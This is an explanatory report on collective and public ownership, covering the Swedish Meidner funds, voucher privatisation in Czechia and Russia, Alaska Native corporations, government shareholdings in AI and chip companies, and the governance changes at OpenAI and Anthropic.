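Burdín's results fit this explanation without proving it, because most of the worker-run firms started with between six and 18 people. There is much less evidence about very large cooperatives. Basterretxea and colleagues cite research on ten French worker cooperatives, which suggests that boards struggle with strategy once a cooperative has more than about 250 members. Ulma, which had nine cooperatives by 2022, has dealt with growth by spinning off new ones, so its members could vote on a business small enough to understand.

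## What happened when company shares were given to collective funds or to every citizen?

People usually join a cooperative by choice, but a government can also make people owners by law. In 1976 Swedish unions proposed that large companies issue new shares every year to union-run funds, which would eventually have owned most of Swedish industry. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a centre-right government abolished it in 1991. In the 1990s the Czech and Russian governments offered shares to every citizen, and control soon passed to investment funds and company managers. Alaska Natives still own the corporations that Congress created for them in 1971, largely because they cannot sell their shares.

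### How the Meidner plan would have worked

The plan grew out of a side effect of equal pay. Sweden's main trade union confederation demanded the same wage for the same work at every company. If a modern car plant could afford 120 kronor an hour and an old textile mill only 100, a common wage of 100 left the car plant's owners with an extra 20 kronor for every hour worked. The unions called this money "excess profits". They could not claim it as higher pay for the car workers without giving up equal pay.

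The confederation's economist Rudolf Meidner, working with Anna Hedborg, proposed taking it in shares instead. Meidner (1978), in *Employee Investment Funds*, also wanted the plan to counteract the concentration of wealth and give employees more influence over the economy. Each year, companies with more than 50 or 100 employees would issue new shares worth 20 percent of their pre-tax profits to the funds. The cash would stay in the business, and the funds could never sell the shares. Ikebe (2022), in *Contradictions of Social Democracy*, explains that the new shares also had to carry full votes, which mattered because some old Swedish shares had 1,000 times as many votes as others in the same company.

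Take a company with 1,000 shares worth 1,000 kronor each, which earns a 10 percent profit on its capital, or 100,000 kronor. It gives the fund 20 new shares, worth 20,000 kronor, so the fund owns 20 shares out of 1,020, or just under 2 percent. The next year the company has slightly more capital, earns slightly more, and issues 20.4 shares. The fund then owns 3.9 percent. If the profit rate is *r*, the fund's stake after *t* years is

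1 − 1 / (1 + 0.2*r*)^*t*

del Rosal (2025), in *Los fondos de inversión de los asalariados en Suecia*, derives this formula and calculates that the fund would gain a majority in the 36th year at a 10 percent profit rate. The table also shows when it would reach smaller stakes.

| Profit on capital | Years to own 10% | Years to own 25% | Years to own a majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 11 | 29 | 70 |
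| 10% | 6 | 15 | 36 |
| 15% | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| 20% | 3 | 8 | 18 |

The formula assumes that nobody else buys new shares. The fund would take longer to reach a majority if private investors bought them too, and less time if it spent its dividends on extra shares. It might have gained effective control well before it had a majority, since many small shareholders do not vote.

Under S. 4825, by contrast, the public fund would receive half of each company at once. Meidner's slower method gave investors time to adjust, but also decades to resist. Since a company with no profits would issue no shares, multinationals would have had a reason to report profits in other countries.

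### The law that parliament passed

The 1976 union congress accepted Meidner's report as a basis for further work. The Social Democrats, the unions' political allies, lost power that autumn and spent the next seven years weakening the plan. A 1978 compromise covered only companies with more than 500 employees. In 1981 the party dropped compulsory share issues, so the funds would have to buy shares at market prices.

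The 1983 law created five regional funds. Westerberg (2022), in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*, describes its main limits:

- Companies paid for the funds through a 20 percent tax on profits above 500,000 kronor and a small payroll charge. Each fund could receive 400 million kronor a year, and only until 1990.
- No fund could hold more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company. It could hand half of its votes to the local union.
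- The government appointed the boards, on which union representatives filled seven of the nine seats.

*Work, Justice, and Collective Capital Institutions* (Furendal and O'Neill, 2022) points out that even if all five funds had bought the legal maximum of one company's shares, together they would have had only 40 percent of its votes.

These concessions did not satisfy employers. On 4 October 1983, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched against the funds in Stockholm, in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. Business groups had been campaigning since 1978, and del Rosal reports that they spent more on it than all five parties in parliament spent on the 1982 election. Even the finance minister seemed unenthusiastic, as a photographer caught him writing a disparaging poem about his own scheme during the parliamentary debate.

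### What the funds bought and where the money went

The funds behaved much like ordinary investment companies. By the end of 1991 they held 20.1 billion kronor, about three-quarters of it in listed shares. Together they owned 2.6 percent of the Stockholm stock market, which gave them little influence. When one fund with a large investment in the clothing chain H&M wanted an outside candidate on the board, the majority owner refused.

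They also invested in small businesses, with poor results. A successor body later sold these stakes for 310 million kronor, about half their estimated value. The body's own expert counted only five growth companies among the 52. Selling in a hurry during a recession probably made the losses worse.

Researchers disagree about how well the funds performed. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, found that the funds generally met their financial targets, while Westerberg found that they fell slightly short. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring performance at different dates. At the end of 1989, the funds were 7.7 billion kronor ahead of their target for supporting public pensions, but share prices then fell, and two years later they were 2.3 billion behind. Government auditors found that the funds had done somewhat worse than the market as a whole.

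The centre-right government that took office in October 1991 abolished the funds with its first bill. It wanted to distribute the money so widely that the Social Democrats could not bring the funds back. About 6.5 billion kronor went into two venture capital companies, and the businesses that had paid the profits tax received shares in them. Around 20 billion, including gains from a later rise in share prices, went to research foundations and universities. One of the venture capital companies, Bure, became a major investor in private schools and hospitals, which was far from what Meidner had intended.

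### Why so few people defended them

Ikebe argues that business opposition came too late to defeat the original plan. The Social Democrats' leaders had already weakened it by February 1978, two months before the first organised business campaign. They believed in a mixed economy and worried that the plan would discourage investment. The dates support this argument, although the leaders may have weakened the plan because they expected a fierce reaction from business. The campaign better explains why the later, weaker funds were unpopular. Between September 1981 and August 1982, public opposition to them rose from 38 to 57 percent and support fell from 27 to 15 percent.

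How much workers wanted the plan is less clear. Ikebe points to strong support among 18,000 union members who answered questions about it in 1975, while del Rosal thinks most workers were fairly indifferent. Both could be right, because the 18,000 had taken part in a union study campaign about the plan and were probably keener than the average member.

The design gave everyone else little reason to care. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, notes that the Meidner plan offered individual workers nothing and left out public employees. This seems to support Jay Hammond's view that people defend a fund only if it sends them money, but the funds Sweden actually set up were too small to test it. Paying out three percent of their 20.1 billion kronor each year would have given each Swede about 70 kronor, and few people would protest to keep a payment that small.

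Most voters do not seem to have felt strongly about the funds, which they ranked sixth among the issues in the 1982 election and sixteenth in 1985. The Social Democrats won both elections.

### How vouchers became shares

After communism collapsed, Czechoslovakia and Russia had thousands of state companies to sell, but few citizens had enough savings to buy them. Both governments issued vouchers that citizens could exchange for shares, a form of universal basic capital on a very large scale.

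The Czechoslovak programme began in 1992, and the Czech Republic continued it after the country split:

1. Any adult citizen could buy a booklet of 1,000 points for about a week's pay.
2. The government set a price in points for shares in each company. People could bid for shares themselves or give their points to a private investment fund, which would bid for them.
3. If people bid for fewer shares than were available, they got what they had asked for, and the remaining shares went into another round at a lower price. If they bid for far too many, nobody got any, and the government raised the price.
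4. People who had used a fund received shares in the fund, not in the companies it bought.

Funds collected about 70 percent of the points in the first wave. One of them, Harvard Capital (no relation to the university), attracted hundreds of thousands of people by promising to pay ten times the price of the booklet. Using a fund made sense for people who could not study 1,500 companies, but it gave control of the companies to managers who owned very little of them.

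Suppose a fund owns 20 percent of a factory and pays its manager 2 percent of the fund's value each year. The manager persuades the factory to sell a machine worth 10 million koruna to the manager's own company for 4 million. That company gains 6 million, while the fund loses 1.2 million, which reduces the manager's annual fee by only 24,000. Czechs called this "tunnelling", and weak protection for small shareholders made it hard to stop. The state also still owned much of the banks that had founded many of the largest funds, so it kept indirect influence over some supposedly private companies.

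From October 1992, Russia gave every citizen, including children, a voucher. People could sell their voucher, put it into a fund or use it at an auction of company shares. The auctions generally divided the shares among the vouchers offered, so if people offered 1,000 vouchers for 20,000 shares, each voucher bought 20.

Insiders had the first choice, however. Nearly three-quarters of companies chose a scheme that let managers and workers buy 51 percent of the voting shares cheaply before the public could bid. Workers owned most of these shares on paper. But managers kept the share register and decided who had a job, and they could buy shares for very little from workers who had gone months without pay. (Some of Russia's most valuable oil and metals companies went to tycoons through a separate scheme in 1995, in which banks lent the government money in return for shares as security.)

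### Did the new owners run companies better?

Kočenda's *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance* found that ownership of Czech companies privatized through vouchers was already quite concentrated by 1996 and became steadily more so over the next three years. The largest shareholder usually had the decisive say.

Concentrated ownership could have helped the companies, because an owner with a large stake has more reason to watch the managers. Claessens, Djankov and Pohl (2012) took this view in *Ownership and Corporate Governance*, using data from 1992 to 1995, and credited the investment funds with a key part in improving Czech companies. In *Ownership Concentration and Corporate Performance in the Czech Republic*, Claessens and Djankov followed 706 companies up to 1997 and found that those with more concentrated ownership had higher profits and labour productivity.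 A company's characteristics had only a limited influence on who ended up owning it, which makes it less likely that large investors had just picked the best companies. However, they describe their results as only "weakly robust".

The results also depended on who the large owner was. Kocenda and Svejnar, in *Ownership and Firm Performance after Large-Scale Privatization*, studied nearly every medium and large company in the Czech programme. Foreign owners with large stakes increased sales and profits compared with companies that the state still owned. Domestic private owners reduced sales and labour costs but did not increase profits. Some domestic owners may have been taking money out of their companies, but they may also have lacked the foreigners' capital and experience.

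Comparisons between countries give no clear evidence that fast privatisation helped growth. Russia and the Czech Republic privatised quickly using vouchers, and their economies shrank or grew slowly in the 1990s, while Poland and Slovenia privatised more slowly and grew faster. But these countries differed in many other ways, so vouchers may not have caused the gap in growth.

### The Alaska Native corporations

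In 1971 the US Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims with about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. It gave the land and most of the money to new corporations instead of tribal governments. People with at least one-quarter Native ancestry who were alive on 18 December 1971 could enrol, and each generally received 100 shares in a regional corporation. Most also received shares in a village corporation. Shareholders elect the directors and receive any dividends, but the law banned them from selling their shares for 20 years.

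Some regions had oil, timber or minerals and others had very little. The law therefore requires each of the 12 regional corporations with land to divide 70 percent of its timber and mineral revenue among all 12, in proportion to their numbers of shareholders. If a corporation with 5 percent of the shareholders earns $100 million from a mine, it keeps $30 million and gets back 5 percent of the other $70 million, for a total of $33.5 million.

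This pooling insures each region against having poor land. It also works like a 66.5 percent tax on that corporation's mining revenue, which gives the corporation a reason to invest in hotels or construction instead. The corporations spent years in court over what counted as shared revenue before settling in 1982.

Most of the regional corporations did badly at first, because they had large legal bills and few experienced managers. The economist Steve Colt estimated that they lost about 80 percent of their original cash in business operations over two decades. Two of them, Bering Straits and Chugach, filed for bankruptcy protection. A temporary tax rule helped others by letting them sell their accumulated losses to profitable companies, which used the losses to cut their own tax bills.

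The Alaska Native corporations' finances later improved. The regional corporation NANA owns the land under Red Dog, one of the world's largest zinc mines, and shares much of its royalty income with the other regions. Native corporations also have special access to federal contracts, including the right to win large ones without competing bids. Arctic Slope Regional Corporation now has billions of dollars in annual sales. It is unclear how much the ownership structure contributed, because a huge zinc deposit and privileged access to government contracts would help almost any owner.

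As 1991 approached, many Alaska Natives feared that poorer shareholders would sell their shares and outsiders would gain control of the land. Congress therefore extended the ban on sales until a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it.

The cut-off date caused a longer dispute. Natives born after it received no shares and had to wait for a relative to leave or give them some. Congress later let each corporation decide whether to issue shares to them, which gave families conflicting interests. If a corporation pays $10 million a year to 5,000 shareholders, each receives $2,000. If it admits 5,000 younger people on equal terms, each person receives $1,000. Two shareholders with four newly admitted children would then receive $6,000 as a family instead of $4,000, while a couple without children would see their income from the shares fall from $4,000 to $2,000.

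Several corporations, including Arctic Slope, NANA and Sealaska, voted to issue shares to younger people. Many of the new shares expire when the holder dies, so that inheritance does not recreate the problem. Alaska's Permanent Fund never faced this dispute, because children qualify for its dividend by living in the state. Any one-off gift of AI shares to citizens would face it, because children born afterwards would be left out.

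### One fund or millions of owners?

A single fund can vote as a bloc and overrule a company's managers, but whoever controls the fund then controls the company. Under the Meidner plan, that would have been union officials. Sweden's politicians dealt with this danger by capping the funds' votes, which gave up most of the influence Meidner had wanted. The funds were also government agencies, so parliament could give their assets away with a single bill. It would have found it much harder to take shares registered to millions of voters.

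Individual shares give people less protection from managers, because small investors tend to rely on each other to check a fund's accounts. Czech investors needed a regulator to check the accounts for them, but the funds emerged very quickly, before the country had adequate rules for them.

Furendal and O'Neill favour collective funds partly because they expect shared ownership to strengthen people's sense of justice. Sweden's funds provide little evidence of this, but they were small, and most people had no part in running them.

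A ban on selling shares stops people from giving them up for quick cash before they know what the shares are worth, and it stops a rich buyer from collecting them. The Alaska Native corporations suggest that such a ban can keep ownership in the same community for more than 50 years. The ban does not stop the corporation from selling its assets or losing them to creditors.

Preventing shareholders from selling their shares protects them, but it also has disadvantages. At 5 percent interest, a share that pays $500 a year is worth about $10,000, but its owner cannot sell it to put a deposit on a house or pay for an operation. Without a market, there is no share price to show when managers are doing badly, and managers need not fear a takeover. Unhappy shareholders can only try to vote the directors out, which requires someone to organise thousands of them.

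One compromise would be to let people sell their shares only to a common fund, at a price set by an independent valuer. The fund could then give those shares to newcomers, including people born after the cut-off. But it would need a lot of cash if many people wanted to sell at once, as they probably would after bad news. The valuer would also have no market price to work from, and sellers would have good reason to suspect that the price was too low.

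## Can a government regulate companies it partly owns?

Unlike the Alaska Native corporations, a government with shares in an AI company can rewrite the laws that the company has to obey. A safety rule that lowered the company's value would also shrink the public's dividend, so the government would have a financial reason not to adopt it. In the US, public power plants, hospitals and water utilities break environmental law somewhat more often than private ones. There is much less evidence about companies that a government only partly owns.

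### What a safety rule would cost the public

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, and a new rule makes it test every model for six months before release. Investors expect lower profits, so the company's value falls by 10 percent, or $100 billion. The table shows the loss to a public fund that pays out 5 percent of its value each year to 342 million people.

| Public stake | Fund's loss | Cut in yearly payout | Cut per person |
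| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $2 billion | $100 million | $0.29 |
| 50% | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.31 |

These amounts are small because the example covers only one company. If a rule took 10 percent off the whole $7 trillion fund that S. 4825's supporters predict, the yearly payment would fall by about $100 per person, which voters would notice.

The rule could still be worth having. If it prevented accidents that would have cost the public $200 billion, the public would come out ahead even if it owned half the company. A government that weighed every cost would count the full $100 billion loss no matter who owned the shares. Ownership matters because politicians may care more about a cut in voters' payments than about an equal loss to private investors.

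Governments without shares face a milder version of this conflict. The tax law professor Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, cites the economist Dean Baker's argument that the 21 percent corporate tax already makes the government a kind of partner in every company. If the company in the example paid the full rate, a permanent fall in profits that cost shareholders $100 billion would also cost the government about $27 billion in future tax. A 2 percent stake would raise the government's total loss to $29 billion, and a 50 percent stake to $77 billion. By this calculation, a small stake barely changes the government's incentive to regulate lightly.

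But share prices are much easier to follow than future tax receipts. In July 2026 President Trump told CNBC that the government had made "60 or $70 billion in eight months" on its Intel shares. A president who boasts about a share price may be reluctant to approve a rule that would lower it.

### Do governments go easy on what they own?

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities that do similar work. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities, 89 percent of them public. Their estimates adjust for factors including facility size, past violations, local incomes and differences between states.

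| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any clean-air violation | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean-air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
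| Formal action on a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Only about 5 percent of the power plants and hospitals had a high-priority violation in a given year, so "20 percent more likely" means about one extra violator for every 100 facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of facility to the clean-air comparison, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant. The monitoring result is probably the best evidence about management, because a utility can break a health limit when its river is dirty, but its staff control whether the water is tested on time.

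Politics may explain why publicly owned utilities are harder to regulate than private ones. A private utility can often pass the cost of new equipment on to customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise rates. A regulator that fines a city's water utility takes money from the residents it is trying to protect, and it can't realistically shut the utility down. Public agencies also have powerful political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over its Tellico Dam, Congress gave it an exemption.

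Konisky did not think the results settled the case for private ownership. Water Online (2015) quotes him as hoping that people would not respond with "Privatize! Privatize!"

Only some of this applies to minority stakes. A part-owned AI company would still have private investors who want profits, and it could raise money without asking a city council. The government would also still gain money overall by fining it. If the government owned 2 percent of a company and fined it $1 billion, the government's shares would lose about $20 million in value. With a 50 percent stake, they would lose about $500 million, still less than the fine. The political explanation applies better, since a company that pays voters a dividend would also have supporters in Congress. But the study did not test whether governments go easier on companies because they earn money from owning shares in them.

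### What happened after Washington bought shares

The most closely watched case is Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to release $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded to Intel, and received 433.3 million shares in return. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts the shares' value at about $61 billion at their peak on 22 June 2026 and $24 billion on 6 November. Even after that fall, they were worth 2.75 times what the government paid.

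The government promised to vote with Intel's board, but Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists exceptions, including any proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. The government also received warrants, which are rights to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its chipmaking business, or foundry, falls below 51 percent. At the November share price of $56.28, using the warrants would gain the government roughly $8.7 billion at other shareholders' expense. Intel therefore has a strong reason to keep its factories, even though the government has no seat on the board.

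Court documents suggest that the government used its other powers to get the shares. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Intel's notes record a Commerce Department lawyer warning the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer also urged Intel to consider how the administration's support could help it, for instance in its dealings with customers. The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. A shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing the directors and the Commerce Department over what he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A federal judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

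Intel did get some relief from the government as part of the deal. The Commerce Department agreed to treat most of Intel's obligations under its main grant agreement as discharged, as far as the law allows. Other companies have made similar bargains:

- The Defense Department bought $400 million of preferred shares in the rare-earth miner MP Materials in 2025. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years and a buyer for the magnets from a planned factory.
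- Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in exchange for permission to export, as Fortune (2025) reported. If such sales reached $10 billion, the government would receive $1.5 billion. Banning them again on security grounds would cost it that income.

In these cases the government gave a company something valuable in exchange for shares or revenue. None of them shows a government that already owned shares becoming lenient, such as by dropping an investigation to protect the public's investment. Such leniency would also be hard to detect at AI companies. Axios notes that a financial interest in their growth would fit the Trump administration's existing hands-off policy, so light regulation after the government bought shares might have nothing to do with owning them.

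The golden share in U.S. Steel creates a different kind of pressure. It pays no dividends, so the government loses no income if the company's value falls. But in September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration reportedly threatened to use its veto. This may have been good for the town, but it shows how quickly a government can start protecting local jobs with a veto it was granted on national security grounds.

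### Would votes make AI safer?

Supporters of public ownership want the government to have votes in AI companies because regulation is often slow. An agency may need a new law, evidence and months of consultation before it can act, and a company could release several more models in that time. Senator Sanders argues that voting shares and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) treats the main issue as whether the public gets a real say in how a few companies change work and public debate. It argues that public stakes in companies such as Volkswagen and Renault have limited the movement of jobs abroad.

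The public also has more reason than private investors to care about accidents. Suppose releasing a model early would add $20 billion to a company's value but expose the public to $30 billion of expected harm. Private owners would gain up to $20 billion and bear little of the harm. A public that owned half the company would gain $10 billion and bear $30 billion, so it should vote against the release. A regulator with no shares would count only the $30 billion of harm. In this example, a public owner has more reason to object than a private one but less than an independent regulator.

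Shareholders usually vote once a year, while managers decide when to release a model. The public would therefore influence those decisions mainly through the directors it elected, and directors can block only what they know about. The German state of Lower Saxony has about a fifth of Volkswagen's votes and two seats on its supervisory board. Volkswagen still cheated on diesel emissions tests for years, until American regulators exposed it in 2015.

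A law could let a regulator block the release of an AI system even if the government owned no shares in the company, just as drug companies cannot sell a new medicine until the government approves it. Board seats would also give the government access to internal plans and a chance to object to dangers that no rule anticipated. But a company can challenge a regulator's decision in court much more easily than it can challenge a vote in a private board meeting.

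Avi-Yonah wants the government to have a golden share in the leading AI companies because it would give regulators control. He adds that voters might blame a government shareholder for any serious harm, which he thinks could discourage politicians from investing. The risk of blame could also make them more careful owners, or tempt them to play down an accident.

### The case against public shareholders

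Sanders and Schneier expect a government with AI shares to remove regulations, discourage competition and promote AI even where it is unsuitable. They think AI billionaires are open to public stakes because the billionaires expect to gain more from favourable policies than they would lose in shares. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, similarly warns that a small public stake could become "political insurance".

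That insurance might be expensive. Giving away 5 percent of a $1 trillion company would cost its owners $50 billion. If they feared a rule that would cut its value by 10 percent, the gift would have to reduce the chance of that rule by slightly more than 50 percentage points to pay for itself. The gift would be a better bargain if they feared something worse, such as a forced break-up.

Sanders and Schneier cite Norway as a precedent, saying its dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. But Norway depends on oil mostly through taxes and direct ownership of oil fields, not through its fund's minority shareholdings. The example therefore also counts against their preference for taxing data centres' electricity, because a government that relied on that tax would have a reason to welcome more data centres.

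American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* raises the concern that government directors would use AI companies for unrelated political aims, and that businesses would choose AI tools to please the White House. Some people in Trump's circle share part of this concern. Axios reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, has cautioned against government stakes in AI companies, partly because of what they could mean with Democrats in power.

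The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose work inspired S. 4825, reply that a fund created by Congress would be more transparent than the Intel deal and would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Those rules would stop an official from regulating a company while personally owning its shares, but they would not help much when the government itself is the shareholder.

### One owner of every competitor

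A fund with large stakes in several AI companies would have a reason to discourage competition between them. Suppose company A could cut its prices and win customers from company B. A's profit would rise by $1 billion and B's would fall by $3 billion. An investor who owned only A would favour the price cut. A fund that owned half of each company would gain $0.5 billion from A but lose $1.5 billion from B, so it would prefer A to keep its prices high.

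Common ownership could also discourage a dangerous race. If A could take $1 billion of profit from B by skipping a month of safety tests, the fund would gain nothing overall, and the public would face a greater risk of an accident. The fund would therefore want A to finish the tests, so common ownership could make AI safer as well as more expensive.

Private investors already create a weaker version of the competition problem that American Action Forum sees in S. 4825. Google holds non-voting shares in Anthropic, a direct competitor, and index funds own shares in most large listed companies. A public fund that owned half of every company would have far more power than either.

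### How well would the remedies work?

Kalash proposes that a public fund hold only a small stake, with its votes suspended or capped. Without votes, the fund could not put political allies on company boards or tell competitors to raise their prices. But a non-voting share loses just as much value as a voting one when a safety rule reduces profits, so the conflict over dividends would remain. The public would also give up the influence that supporters of S. 4825 want most.

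A second remedy is to keep the shares away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. Officials would then not have to report a fall in the fund's value to their own minister. However, Konisky and Teodoro found that publicly owned facilities paid fines less often than private ones, even though most of the public facilities belonged to local governments and federal and state agencies enforced the law. Norway also keeps its fund separate, at the central bank, yet the finance minister intervened when ethical rules threatened the fund's technology shares. A separate fund would also not stop legislators from weakening a safety law to protect their voters' payments.

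Kalash also wants a firm rule that part-owned companies get no exemption from antitrust, liability or safety law and no preference in government contracts. Open bidding would make favouritism in contracts easier to spot. By contrast, S. 4825 protects the fund's directors from some shareholder lawsuits. Kalash's rule would prevent open favours, but an agency could still help a company quietly by not investigating it, and US courts rarely force agencies to investigate.

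If injured users and state governments could sue an AI company themselves, a federal agency reluctant to enforce the law could not protect the company completely. Congress could still take away the right to sue, but it would have to do so in public.

The government could also divide shareholder rights between two bodies. A fund would receive the income but have no votes, while a safety regulator would hold a golden share, which would pay no income and let the regulator block only specified dangers. The regulator's budget would not depend on AI profits, and the fund could not interfere with safety decisions. The president and Congress would still have power over both bodies, so the regulator would need secure funding and leaders whom a president could not easily dismiss.

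## How have AI companies' own promises to share control and profit held up?

Two leading AI companies have voluntarily promised to put humanity's interests ahead of their investors'. OpenAI gave control to a non-profit and capped what investors could earn, while Anthropic gave a trust the power to elect most of its board. Neither the non-profit nor the trust answers to voters or members. OpenAI's non-profit fired the chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back four days later. In 2025 it kept its formal control but exchanged its claim on all profits above the cap for about 26 percent of the company. The Anthropic trust's power has not yet faced a public test.

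### A limit on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the common good. It needed far more money for computing than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. OpenAI announced that it would cap the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and everything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

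The non-profit therefore had two of the most valuable rights in the company, control and a claim on whatever remained after everyone else had been paid. Two rules were meant to stop its directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

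OpenAI negotiated its profit cap separately with each investor. According to an online post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Sam Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". OpenAI later changed the rules so the caps would rise over time. Outsiders never had the figures to work out how rich OpenAI would have to become before the non-profit received anything.

### Four days in November 2023

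On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not need anyone's permission. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on it and no power to vote the directors out.

After OpenAI's board removed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and the great majority of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* An independent review later found that the board had removed him because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety.

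The employees had no vote, but the board could not stop them from leaving. If they had all left, the non-profit would have controlled a company with software and contracts but no staff to run them. Skilled kibbutz members also gained bargaining power from better jobs elsewhere, but they mostly left one at a time. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together for a single employer that could afford to hire them all and already supplied OpenAI's computers.

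The employees who signed the letter also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to outside investors, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. An employee who expected to sell $2 million of shares had a strong reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of the board's complaint. Many of them probably also admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, and we can't tell from the letter which of these motives led them to sign.

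The board weakened its position by explaining so little to the public and the staff, and a better-prepared board might have won. But the episode shows that the power to dismiss a chief executive is worth much less when the staff and the main investor can rebuild the company somewhere else. The staff used their bargaining power to protect the chief executive from the board, which was supposed to represent the public.

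Researchers' power to influence AI companies by threatening to leave may not last. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. If such plans succeed, companies will need their researchers less.

### What two states saved

OpenAI's next restructuring plan, as first proposed, would have ended the non-profit's control of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

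Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* says investors in two recent funding rounds had reportedly obtained the right to take back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not end the non-profit's control by certain deadlines.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could object because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to use that power. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) complained of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. By then, OpenAI had already announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

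The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. Its main terms were:

- The foundation received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27 percent, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported.
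- It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI did not disclose how many.
- Only the foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. Mondaq lists this among Delaware's conditions, along with advance notice to the attorney general of major changes in governance.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
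- On safety and security, the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests.

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that OpenAI made to the attorneys general. It calls the resulting plan a substantial improvement on the first but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission".

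### What the cap was worth

OpenAI no longer has a profit cap. It says its foundation now holds ordinary shares and gains in proportion with every other shareholder. Compared with the cap, this gives the foundation more money for its public purposes if OpenAI does moderately well, but much less if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable.

Suppose investors had put in $50 billion with an average cap of ten times their money, so they could receive at most $500 billion in total. These numbers are invented because the real caps are secret. The table assumes that someone buys OpenAI for the stated price and the proceeds go to everyone with a claim.

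| Value of OpenAI | Non-profit's share under the cap | Foundation's 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $852 billion | $352 billion | $222 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example the foundation does better without the cap until OpenAI is worth about $676 billion. If OpenAI is worth $10 trillion, the foundation is $6.9 trillion worse off, or about $840 for every person in the world. The warrant would reduce the gap, but to close it, it would have to raise the foundation's stake from 26 to 95 percent. Even if the caps had risen tenfold by then, to $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received half of the company's value, nearly twice what 26 percent is worth.

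The non-profit's 26 percent stake can also shrink when OpenAI sells new shares. Under the old structure, each new investor would instead have added another capped claim that OpenAI had to pay before the non-profit got anything.

Obsolete quotes Altman's explanation that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". With several strong competitors, no single company was likely to earn such large profits. But then the cap would rarely have applied, and keeping it would have cost investors little. A better argument for dropping it is that ordinary shares are simpler to value and trade, which helps a company that has to keep raising money.

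The timing supports a less generous reading, because OpenAI removed the 100-times limit on returns around the time it might have started to affect investors. An investor who bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion would have reached the limit at a value of $300 billion, or somewhat higher allowing for dilution. The foundation's stake in October 2025 implied a value of about $500 billion.

### OpenAI since the restructuring

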